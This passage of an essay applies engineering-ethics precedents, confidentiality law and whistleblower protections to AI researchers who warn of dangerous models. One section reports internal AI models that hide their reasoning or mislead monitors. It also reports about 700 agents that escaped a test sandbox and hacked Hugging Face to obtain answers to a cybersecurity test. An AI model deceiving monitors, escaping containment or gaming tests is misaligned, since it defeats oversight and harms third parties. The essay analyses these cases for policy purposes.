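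The engineers sued, and in January 1975 IEEE, which was not a party to the lawsuit, filed a friend-of-the-court brief. IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten promise to protect public safety, so an employer who fires an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. If courts had accepted this, the code of ethics would have become part of every engineer's job terms. The courts never ruled on the argument because the engineers settled for a total of $75,000. They had weakened their case by denying involvement when managers first asked about the leaked criticism.

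Virginia Edgerton's case was smaller, and IEEE handled it more fully. In 1977 she worked for New York City on a computer system for prosecutors. The city intended to run it on the same machine that dispatched police cars, and she feared the extra load would delay emergency responses. When her manager rejected the concern, she sent a memorandum to the committee overseeing the project, and the city fired her. An IEEE committee investigated and concluded that she had acted properly. IEEE later gave both Edgerton and the BART engineers an award for service in the public interest. Roger Boisjoly, the *Challenger* engineer, received a comparable award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

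Awards and favourable reports may help a dismissed engineer find other work, but they come after the dismissal, and neither BART nor New York City had to heed IEEE. Any protection from a court would have depended on wrongful-dismissal law, which varies by state. IEEE's ethics hotline, which ran from 1996 to 1997, offered advice earlier, while people still had their jobs. In 2015, members were still trying to restore something like it.

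After a complaint and a hearing, IEEE can also censure, suspend or expel a member who breaks its code. An employee could therefore file a complaint against a manager who belongs to IEEE and retaliated against them for reporting a danger. At worst, the manager would lose a membership that the job almost certainly does not require. There seems to be no public case of IEEE expelling a member for endangering the public or for keeping quiet about a danger.

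In these cases, the employer acted much faster than the licensing board, which matters to an engineer deciding whether to speak. BART fired its three engineers within weeks of their appeal to the directors. Missouri's licensing board filed its complaint against Duncan and Gillum more than two and a half years after the walkways fell, and the litigation lasted until 1988. The court's view that a board may act before a collapse would shorten that delay, but only if somebody reports the danger to the board in time.

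## How grave and how certain a danger must be before the duty applies

Engineers who may lose their jobs over a warning need to know when a danger is serious enough to require one. Clause II.1.a covers circumstances that "endanger life or property", but it gives no minimum probability or number of deaths. The Board of Ethical Review's test in Case 88-6 is whether the danger is probable and whether it is reasonably certain that nobody inside the organization will act. That test is easy to apply to sewage ponds that will overflow in the next big storm. An AI researcher may have only a few bad evaluation results, or a forecast about a system that nobody has built yet, so the board's opinions on incomplete evidence are a better guide.

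### Products that pass their tests

In NSPE's Case 96-4, *Software Design Testing* (1996), an engineer worked for a company that wrote specialised software for nuclear, air-quality and water-quality facilities. The software passed extensive tests under the existing standards, but the engineer knew that a standards body was about to release new draft standards that it might not meet. More tests would be very costly and would delay the software by at least six months. The company would fall behind its competitors, jobs might be lost, and the public would pay much higher utility rates in the meantime. Management wanted the software to be safe and asked the engineer whether to test further.

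The board held that the engineer was professionally obliged to recommend more testing of the software and explain why it was needed. It accepted that cost matters in deciding how much testing is enough, and left that decision to each engineer's "reasonable professional judgment". But it wanted the engineer to keep money, jobs and delay out of the technical recommendation, so that the company could weigh them knowing the technical facts. The engineer generally believed that the software was safe, so the obligation to speak up inside a company can begin before anyone is convinced that people are in danger. The board did not consider what the engineer should do if the company refused.

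An AI evaluator could apply this ruling directly. A model may pass every test the company has, but the evaluator may know of a newer method that would probably find more failures. By the board's reasoning, the evaluator should tell the managers about the method and leave concerns about the launch date to them.

In the product-safety hearing case, NSPE's *Public Health, Safety and Welfare* (2016), the company did refuse. The board found the refusal "not unreasonable", since no specific standard covered the product and the engineer had a general worry but no "clear or demonstrative" safety concern. But the board also said the engineer could testify at the government's hearing after leaving the company, and it expected an engineer with a good-faith safety concern to tell the appropriate agency.

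So the same evidence was too weak to make the company's refusal unreasonable but strong enough to take to the government. This makes some sense, because a company that agrees to more tests pays for them, whereas an agency already writing standards loses little by hearing a worry that turns out to be unfounded. The result is harder to reconcile with the "reasonably certain" standard of Case 88-6. One difference is that the city engineer would have been accusing her own employer, while the witness in 2016 would have been helping to write rules for a whole industry. An AI researcher could likewise tell a standards agency about a type of risk well before having good evidence that the employer's own model was dangerous.

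### Harms that have not happened yet

The board has dealt with forecasts mainly in cases about flooding. In NSPE's *Public Health and Safety* (2018), Case 18-9, a developer planned houses near a coast in an area with no building code. The developer's engineer concluded from new weather data and a recently developed algorithm that the houses should be able to withstand a projected 100-year storm surge, which has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. The developer refused because of the cost. The board presumed the engineer's belief was reasonable and in good faith. It held that the engineer should keep trying to persuade the developer and, if that failed, withdraw from the project. It did not require a report about the houses, though it said the engineer should consider asking local officials to adopt better building codes.

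Case 21-2 concerned a new bridge over a tidal marsh. The engineer thought the bridge might make some homes upstream uninhabitable a decade or more sooner as the sea rose, but the client would not pay for a detailed study unless regulators asked for one. In NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, the board held that engineers must consider future harms that are "reasonably likely and significant", whether or not the law requires it. An engineer who is reasonably certain of such harm, and whose client still refuses the study, should put the concern in a report for regulators and the public.

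The board drew a sharper line in Case 24-01. Engineer L suspected that stormwater from a development could reach a community's drinking water, but the client suspended the work before L could assess the risk. According to NSPE's *Balancing Client Directives and Public Welfare*, L did nothing unethical by keeping quiet at that stage, because an unstudied "concern" does not amount to a "fact". L later did more studies, found a real risk and told the client, who refused to pay for protective measures. The board held that L could not ethically continue with the project. Its conclusion describes the concerns as "quantified", but L's estimate was only qualitative, so the studies seem to have mattered more than any number. That helps AI evaluators, who can run tests but can seldom give a reliable probability of disaster.

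Case 24-5 is the best precedent for a manager who wants a dissenter to accept a small risk. Engineer K told a city council that a planned floodwall could, in unlikely conditions, send water into a poor neighbourhood. The council approved the wall without fixing the problem, and the board held in NSPE's *Sustainable Development and Resilient Infrastructure* that K had to carry out the decision. But the board reasoned that city officials are accountable to the people, and AI executives don't answer to voters, so the ruling gives them little support. It would support them more if a legislature had seen the evidence and allowed the release.

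### What is public about the danger at AI labs

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it. Employees with direct knowledge feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company,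 and pointed to a recent delay in training.

The report has so many sources that it would be hard to dismiss as one unhappy employee's opinion. But the sources are anonymous and the article contains no test results, so an outsider can't check how serious the failures were. Staff who ran the tests may have what the board would call facts, but readers of the article have only concerns. The report also doesn't clearly describe an overruled judgment, because the companies have not released the models in question, though they do use unreleased models. Anthropic's staff were using one called "Model 2" heavily for coding and other work even though the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

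The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows that a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of the firms, METR, found that roughly 700 agents had taken part directly (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

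Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

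None of these accounts mentions an injury, but II.1.a covers danger to property as well as life, and a break-in to another company's servers would presumably count. The clause would probably have applied if a manager had overruled a researcher who warned before July that the isolation might fail. Anyone who gives the same warning now can point to an actual escape, but would still have to forecast how much damage a future one might do.

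### A numerical example

Engineers in other fields sometimes compare a danger with a published limit. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, set out several such limits in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE treats a one-in-a-million chance of death per year as broadly acceptable. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the upper limit is 1 in 10,000 per year. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year.

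Consider again the evaluator whose model gave usable help with making a dangerous pathogen in three of forty test conversations. The launch manager objected that the sample was small, but someone who wants the help can keep asking. Suppose the evaluator reasons as follows:

1. About ten people a year who have the intent and some of the skill will try to use the model to make the pathogen.
2. The model's help will make the difference between failure and success for 1 in 100 of them.
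3. One in 100 of those successes will lead to an outbreak that kills about 1,000 people.

The chance of such an outbreak is then 10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000 per year, which means an average of one death a year. In a country of 70 million people, each person's risk is 1 in 70 million per year, far below the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable. But the chance of the outbreak is five times the limit for accidents that kill 50 or more.

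Suppose two colleagues have seen the same forty conversations, and one thinks the danger is ten times greater while the other thinks it is ten times smaller.

| Who is estimating | Chance of the outbreak per year | Risk of death per person per year | Compared with the 1-in-5,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More worried colleague | 1 in 100 | 1 in 7 million | 50 times the limit |
| Evaluator | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 70 million | 5 times the limit |
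| Less worried colleague | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 700 million | Half the limit |

The evaluator thinks the release is intolerable and the less worried colleague doesn't. They may disagree only about whether ten people a year would try to misuse the model or just one, and they can't determine that from the test conversations.

The result also depends on the choice of limit. The 1-in-5,000 figure is for 50 or more deaths, and HSE refers readers elsewhere for ways of extending it to other numbers. If the limit becomes stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people is tolerable only below 1 in 100,000 per year, and even the less worried colleague's estimate is ten times that. A risk within the limit could still call for more testing. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that risks in the middle region are tolerable only when they are as low as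 reasonably practicable, so the manager would need to show that the cost of two more weeks was out of all proportion to the benefit.

A tenfold disagreement matters much less when the danger is human extinction. Evan Hubinger's public estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is roughly a 1 in 100 risk per year for every person alive. That is 100 times the limit for the public, and someone ten times less worried would still put the risk well over the limit. But Hubinger's estimate covers the whole industry, while II.1.a concerns a particular decision by a particular employer, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much of the total risk comes from one decision. If one release accounted for a hundredth of it, that release's risk would be right at the limit, and a tenfold disagreement would again determine whether it was over.

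These limits are only a rough guide to AI. HSE wrote them to explain its own decisions and warned against treating them as rigid. It based the limit for large accidents on the risk from a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautioned that this limit might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

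### Whether a possible catastrophe requires less proof

Engineers already act on dangers that will probably never materialise. A block of flats with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of collapsing and killing its residents would probably stand for centuries, but that risk is ten times HSE's limit for the public. People who want a low threshold of proof for AI can argue that the same reasoning applies to a much larger loss, and that nobody could learn from the mistake afterwards. Where the uncertainty is too great for a proper estimate, HSE's policy is to take precautions if there are sound grounds for thinking that people could be badly hurt, "even if the likelihood of harm is remote".

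OpenAI followed a similar rule this summer. In August it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it said the model had reached that level for cybersecurity and that it would initially limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the company had waited for proof before slowing the release, it might have released the model too early.

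The main objection is that a contested forecast is not an engineering judgment. An engineer who predicts that a beam will fail can draw on tests of steel and on other beams that have failed. No test of a current model can confirm Jacob Coxon's prediction, in posts quoted by Fortune (2026), that there would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything". A very low threshold could also oblige every employee to report almost any release, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. Regulators could not then sort the serious warnings from the rest.

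The first part of this objection goes too far, because forecasting is part of engineering judgment. In Case 63-6, about rival plans for dams, NSPE's board accepted that engineers have to rely on "estimates of indeterminate factors" such as population growth, and that equally qualified engineers can honestly disagree. But the board was defending the engineers' right to argue at a public hearing, and it did not suggest that either should report the other. According to the Online Ethics Center, the board likewise treated a disputed environmental finding in Case 79-2, about a landfill, as a matter for open debate and a decision by the proper public authority.

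These rulings support treating a general forecast differently from a test result. A forecast that AI may kill everyone belongs in public debate, which is where Coxon took it. Reporting it to a regulator would add little, since leaders at both companies have already described such risks in public. But a regulator may have no other way to learn about a failed safeguard or an alarming test result. For that kind of evidence, the greater the possible harm, the less certain researchers should have to be before the duty applies. The one-in-a-billion problem is manageable if researchers must also have what HSE's policy requires, either empirical evidence or a plausible explanation of how the harm would come about.

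### What would narrow the disagreement

One remedy is to agree before testing on what result would stop a release. The evaluator and the less worried colleague would then argue about the threshold before either knew whether the model had crossed it. More test conversations alone would not help them much, because a determined user can keep asking. A controlled trial could inform the second step of the evaluator's estimate by comparing how well people perform a similar but harmless laboratory task with and without the model.

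A dissenter can't rely much on a danger threshold that the employer can move after seeing the results, so it would be better for an outside body to set it, or at least to approve changes. OpenAI's "critical" level seems to have worked in August, but the company said at the time that it was rewriting the framework. The old framework, most of which Axios dates to 2023, may well need replacing, but the rewrite could also move the threshold.

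A written safety case, in which a company argues with evidence that a system is safe enough to operate, would help with the parts of the estimate that nobody can test. Operators of some hazardous sites in Britain already have to produce them. An AI company would have to write down how many people it expected to misuse the model and why. The evaluator could then challenge a specific figure, and if a manager rejected the challenge, there would be a clear record that the evaluator's judgment was overruled. Without a safety case, a manager can always say that the evaluator's concerns were one factor among many.

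Police and intelligence agencies probably know more than an AI lab does about how many people would try to make a pathogen. This weakens the case for requiring researchers to be reasonably certain before they contact an authority, since the authority may have the information they lack. Whistleblower laws such as California's SB 53 set their own thresholds, so a researcher could meet the ethical threshold without qualifying for legal protection under those laws.

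## Whether a confidentiality agreement can silence a safety warning

An AI evaluator who decides to notify an outside authority has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, which probably covers the best evidence of the danger. The NSPE code's two confidentiality clauses create a similar conflict, because II.1.c makes an exception for warnings the code requires and III.4 does not. The Board of Ethical Review had to choose between these clauses in two cases about apartment buildings.

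### Secrets about occupied buildings

In Case 89-7, the owner of an occupied, 60-year-old apartment building hired an engineer to check its structure before a sale, and they agreed to keep the engineer's report confidential. The owner was selling the building "as is" and did not intend to repair anything. The structure was sound, but the owner confided that the electrical and mechanical systems violated applicable codes. The engineer specialised in neither field but realised that the defects could injure the occupants, and told the owner so. The engineer mentioned the conversation briefly in the report and told nobody else.

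In *Duty to Report Safety Violations* (1989), NSPE's board ruled this silence unethical. It conceded that III.4 has no exception for danger and that its earlier opinions had not made clear which parts of the code release an engineer from confidentiality. But it read II.1.c together with the duty to warn in II.1.a, and put that duty first because public safety is "paramount" under the code.

The board interpreted II.1.a broadly here. Nobody had asked this engineer to assess the wiring, so the owner overruled the engineer only in the loose sense of hearing a warning and doing nothing. An AI researcher who learns of a failed safeguard from a colleague on another team is in a similar position.

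In Case 90-5, tenants sued their landlord over defects that made their building unpleasant to live in. The landlord's lawyer hired an engineer as an expert witness, and the engineer found structural defects that the lawsuit had not mentioned and that immediately threatened the tenants' safety. The lawyer said the findings were confidential because they were part of a lawsuit, and the engineer kept quiet. NSPE's board held that the engineer should have made "absolutely certain" that the tenants and the public authorities knew about the danger immediately.

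Under this ruling, the engineer must warn the people in danger as well as officials, which is harder for an AI researcher to do. An engineer can speak directly to the people in one building, but a researcher who wants to warn everyone at risk from a widely used model has to publish. The board didn't examine whether the lawyer was right about the law. Courts do protect some work that experts do for one side of a lawsuit, so an engineer who followed the ruling might still have faced a legal claim. On the law, the board said only that state licensing rules might require the disclosure too.

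Confidentiality still matters when nobody is in danger. In Case 82-2, a home inspector sent the estate agent handling the sale a copy of a buyer's report, which described a house in good condition with a few minor faults. The disclosure weakened the buyer's bargaining position, and the board found it unethical.

Protecting an employer's secrets doesn't justify lying to a regulator, either. In a later case, an engineer's company made water-testing equipment that passed the company's own tests but failed at an independent laboratory. His supervisor asked him to tell regulators that the equipment was on track to meet the standards. NSPE's board held that he had no obligation to mislead them and should agree on a plan with the supervisor before meeting the regulators, or go to the supervisor's boss if that failed. The board thought this would protect the public while preserving the company's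 confidentiality. An AI evaluator who joins managers at a meeting with a government testing institute could follow the same advice.

One consulting engineer tried to prevent the conflict by telling every new client that he would report dangers to the authorities, so clients should think before confiding in him. NSPE's board approved, noting that engineers, unlike lawyers, have no legally protected confidentiality with their clients. It also rejected the idea that the warning was a "wink" inviting clients to hide things. A researcher could similarly ask a lab, before signing its contract, to add a sentence preserving the right to report dangers to public authorities. If the lab refuses, the researcher finds out before depending on its salary.

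### The condition on former employees' testimony

NSPE's board seemed to retreat when the engineer who had resigned from a consumer-products company wanted to testify at a government hearing. The board allowed the testimony only if it disclosed nothing about the product that would violate the engineer's confidentiality agreement. Taken literally, this condition contradicts Case 89-7, where the engineer had also agreed to confidentiality. The board didn't discuss either apartment case in its opinion, and the clauses listed with the opinion include III.4 but not II.1.c. The board may have overlooked the conflict.

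The rulings are compatible if the strength of the evidence explains the different outcomes. The apartment engineers knew of specific defects in occupied buildings. The code required them to report those defects, so the exception in II.1.c applied. The product engineer had only a general worry. If the code doesn't require an engineer to disclose such a worry in detail, the exception doesn't apply and the agreement stands.

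An engineer can often follow the board's advice and take such a worry to an agency without revealing a secret. The product engineer could say that products of this type behave inconsistently and suggest that the agency ask manufacturers for their test results. An AI researcher could likewise tell a regulator which evaluation to request. This works only if the regulator can demand the results. If it can't, and the researcher has a specific finding, such as that a model helps people make a pathogen, the apartment cases are the better guide. They support disclosing as much as the warning requires, even if the contract forbids it.

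### When courts refuse to enforce a secrecy promise

An employer can sue an engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement even if the Board of Ethical Review says that breaking it was right. American courts generally enforce these agreements, with exceptions for public policy. Judges often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the common law. Under its test, a court should not enforce a term if a statute makes it unenforceable, or if a public policy against the term clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Because the policy must clearly outweigh that interest, the test favours the employer in doubtful cases.

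An oil-well dispute from 1972, *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun*, resembles the apartment cases. A surveying company had promised to keep its survey of a well secret. The survey showed that the well had strayed under a neighbour's land, and the company told the neighbour. The well's owners sued the company for breaking its promise. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise, reasoning that enforcing it would discourage people from disclosing crimes.

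Mary Cafasso copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files from General Dynamics, a defence contractor, and used the material to support a fraud claim. In 2011, another federal appeals court upheld the company's claim against her for breach of contract. The court left open whether public policy could ever excuse such copying, but said a whistleblower would have to show that removing the documents was reasonably necessary. A researcher who takes the three alarming test conversations therefore has a much better argument than one who downloads the whole evaluation archive.

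Even employees who have signed nothing owe a duty of confidentiality under agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. Under the Institute's restatements of that law, an agent may reveal confidential information to protect "a superior interest" of another person. In the most recent version's examples, an agent may tell the police about the employer's crime, or tell a private person about illegal conduct by the employer that is harming them. The defects in Case 89-7 violated building rules, so this exception might well have helped that engineer. It is much less certain to help someone who reports a dangerous but lawful AI model.

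The rule for trade secrets is clearer. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people are immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into files. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that cover trade secrets, and those that don't can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from the employee who wasn't notified.

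The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a stronger tool in Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that imposing such an agreement can itself violate the rule, even if it silences no one. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the SEC brought 11 actions for impeding whistleblowers in fiscal year 2024, more than in any earlier year, and the largest penalty so far was $18 million.

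The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Labor have mostly relied on statements declaring that contracts are unenforceable if they stop people from cooperating with the agencies' investigations. Of the four agencies the Government Accountability Office studied, it lists only the Securities and Exchange Commission as taking direct action against restrictive agreements. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars employers from using non-disparagement terms in separation agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace.

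*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of a lab whose safety evaluation reveals that a new model can, with some manipulation, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. If the company also misled investors, an employee could go to the SEC, and Rule 21F-17 would override the confidentiality agreement. But if the company only kept the results to itself, the employee might have no suspected violation to report, and would have to hope that a court found the danger serious enough to outweigh the agreement. California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a bill, are meant to narrow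 this gap.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars, according to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Business Insider, citing Vox, reported that the language had been standard since 2019 and that OpenAI gave some people seven days to sign. At least two asked for more time, and the company pushed back.

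Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. If he had signed, he could not safely have criticised the company, even by repeating what newspapers had already reported.

Engineering codes don't support a non-disparagement clause that stops engineers from criticizing their employer using public facts. Clause III.4 of the NSPE code protects confidential information, and a public fact isn't confidential. Such a clause also removes the freedom to express technical opinions in public, which II.3.b gives engineers. If it has no exception for reports to the authorities, an engineer can't keep it and also obey II.1.a, which requires engineers to notify the appropriate authority when their judgment is overruled and life or property is endangered.

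OpenAI backed down within days of the report. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He admitted that the exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who had signed separation agreements containing the language, apologised internally and said the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. The company then told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its standard paperwork.

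A company that never carried out its threat may still have benefited from it. Outsiders can't tell how many people kept quiet because of the agreement, especially since it forbade them to mention its existence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the period, pointed out how few former employees had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to a practice in which a company regularly states that it has received no secret warrant and deletes the statement if one arrives. Former staff could show they are free to speak with a similar statement.

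The dispute also reached the SEC. Lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to its chair on 1 July 2024, after filing formal complaints in June. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
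- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The second term would have been the most damaging for a safety warning, because a company that must give its consent learns about the report before the government does. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked how many times employees had requested this consent since 2023, whether OpenAI had allowed the disclosures, and whether it had removed the restrictive provisions. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

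OpenAI backed down and changed its own contracts, but the law stayed the same. Bullock and Arnold note that any other frontier lab could propose similar terms. Even without such terms, labs have financial leverage over their staff, because employees of a private company often can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale.

### David Lochridge and the Titan submersible

OceanGate, a small American company, built a submersible called Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its hull was carbon fibre, for which no certification standards existed, and the company avoided outside certification of the vessel. David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, had questioned the structural testing and repeatedly asked for documents on the hull's integrity. In January 2018 he completed a highly critical inspection report.

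OceanGate held a two-hour meeting with Lochridge on 19 January and recorded it. The chief executive, Stockton Rush, told him that "there has to be some confidence in senior management" and pointed out that not everybody at Boeing signs off on the aerodynamics. This is a version of the argument that a single employee rarely knows enough to overrule the company. It would have been more persuasive if OceanGate had shown Lochridge the documents or, like Boeing, had an outside authority that saw the data. Rush also said that Lochridge's idea of how to do things properly was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". The company fired Lochridge shortly afterwards and gave him ten minutes to clear his desk, according to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, which reproduces long passages of the US Coast Guard's findings.

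In February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles many retaliation complaints, alleging that OceanGate had fired him for raising safety concerns. The company responded by suing him for breach of a confidentiality agreement, as CBS News reported. He countersued, and the two sides settled later that year without a trial. He withdrew his OSHA complaint because of the stress of the litigation, according to USAfrica's *Coast Guard OceanGate evaded oversight before Titan tragedy* (2025).

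Lochridge did roughly what the Board of Ethical Review asks of engineers. He put his concerns in writing to the company first and went to a federal agency after the company fired him. The trade-secret immunity may well have covered what he gave OSHA. He still had to pay to defend himself against a lawsuit, which didn't have to succeed to end his complaint.

Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on a dive to the *Titanic*, killing Rush and four others. The hull that failed was one OceanGate had built after scrapping the one Lochridge inspected. It had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it carried passengers towards a wreck at 3,840 metres. Lochridge's complaint about inadequate testing still applied to the new hull, although his inspection findings may not have.

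The Coast Guard's report, published in August 2025, concluded that OceanGate had used firings and the threat of firing to discourage staff and contractors from raising safety concerns. Employees feared for their jobs and for their careers in the wider submersible industry. Lochridge's dismissal was the leading example, but there were others. In 2022 a contractor raised concerns about the navigation system and about a loud bang that passengers had heard inside the vessel. A director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset", and the company sent her home before her contract ended.

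The Coast Guard also criticised the government, calling the failure to investigate the 2018 complaint promptly a missed opportunity for regulators to intervene. Lochridge told GeekWire that "OSHA were handed everything". The investigators recommended better communication between OSHA and the Coast Guard. They thought proper follow-up might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon the *Titanic* trips, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*. OSHA could investigate the firing, but the Coast Guard was responsible for vessels. An AI researcher who reports retaliation to a labour agency can't assume anyone there will assess the model.

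### Why unenforceable agreements still deter

OpenAI never took back anyone's equity and OceanGate never won a judgment at trial, yet both companies gained something from their contracts, and GAO's March 2026 report helps explain how. GAO interviewed specialists at six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise on disclosure, and most said that overly restrictive or unclear agreements discourage people from reporting. Courts would probably not enforce the broadest agreements, but the employees who signed them may not know that.

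Some specialists told GAO that legal fees deter people from speaking up, because they may have to pay a lawyer to learn what an agreement allows and pay again if the employer sues. Fear of being blacklisted by other employers in the field also discourages them. That fear seems especially reasonable in frontier AI, where a handful of companies do most of the hiring.

Some agreements also require people to tell the employer if an investigator contacts them. FTC officials said that such contracts had led some witnesses to refuse or limit their cooperation. Others cooperated only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare its answers.

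The GAO study doesn't estimate how many warnings these agreements have prevented. Such a figure would be hard to produce because people who stay silent don't appear in agency records. GAO also chose its interviewees for their experience with disclosures, so they are likely to have seen the worst cases. But the explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require the employee to be irrational. If a researcher has $2 million in equity and thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the company could lawfully cancel it, the expected loss from speaking is still $100,000, before legal fees.

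Clearer contracts would therefore help more than better court rulings. The specialists especially objected to agreements that don't specify which reporting channels staff may use. A lab could fix this with a short clause that names the channels, says that staff need no permission to contact a public authority, and promises that reporting won't affect their equity. OSHA already applies a similar rule when it approves the settlement of a retaliation complaint, requiring that the agreement leave the employee free to report to the government.

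### What a researcher may disclose, and to whom

The table below assumes a researcher in the United States has specific evidence that a model endangers life. The legal column describes the general position, which state law or a contract's wording may change. Classified information and customers' personal data have separate rules. In every case, it is safer to disclose only what is necessary for the warning.

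A researcher should consult a personal lawyer before taking a warning outside the company, since the company's lawyers represent the company. Legislators are a less certain choice than regulators because few legislators can stop a release, and testimony at an open hearing is not confidential. Going to the press carries the greatest legal risk. Bullock and Arnold observe that even the proposed federal whistleblower act would probably not protect disclosures to the media.

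| Recipient | What the NSPE code supports | What US law generally allows |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | All the evidence of the danger | The same, if the manager is entitled to see the material |
| Company's board of directors | The same evidence, if managers will not act | Usually the same, subject to internal limits on access |
| Researcher's own lawyer | No specific rule | Trade secrets, in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law; otherwise, start with a general description |
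| Regulator | Whatever the warning needs, if the company will not act (II.1.a and II.1.c; Cases 89-7 and 90-5) | Trade secrets on the same terms as for a lawyer; possible securities violations to the SEC, whatever the contract says; uncertain if the danger is lawful |
| Legislator | The same as for a regulator, if the legislator can act on the danger | Probably trade secrets on the same terms, in a private briefing; only non-confidential information in an open hearing |
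| Press | Informed technical opinions (II.3.b), without confidential details | Public facts and personal opinions, unless a valid non-disparagement clause forbids them; no trade-secret immunity |

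## Which outside authorities an AI researcher can notify, and who is protected

A structural engineer who thinks an occupied building is about to collapse can call the city's building department, which can order everyone out. No American agency has that kind of power over an AI model. A researcher who wants to notify "such other authority as may be appropriate" has to choose among offices that can receive a warning but may be unable to act on it. The choice also affects whether the company may lawfully fire the researcher, because most whistleblower laws protect only certain people reporting certain kinds of problems to certain recipients.

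### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous behaviour almost certainly counts. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court might extend the definition to anyone with some responsibility for information security, or limit it to the few people who work on catastrophic risks.

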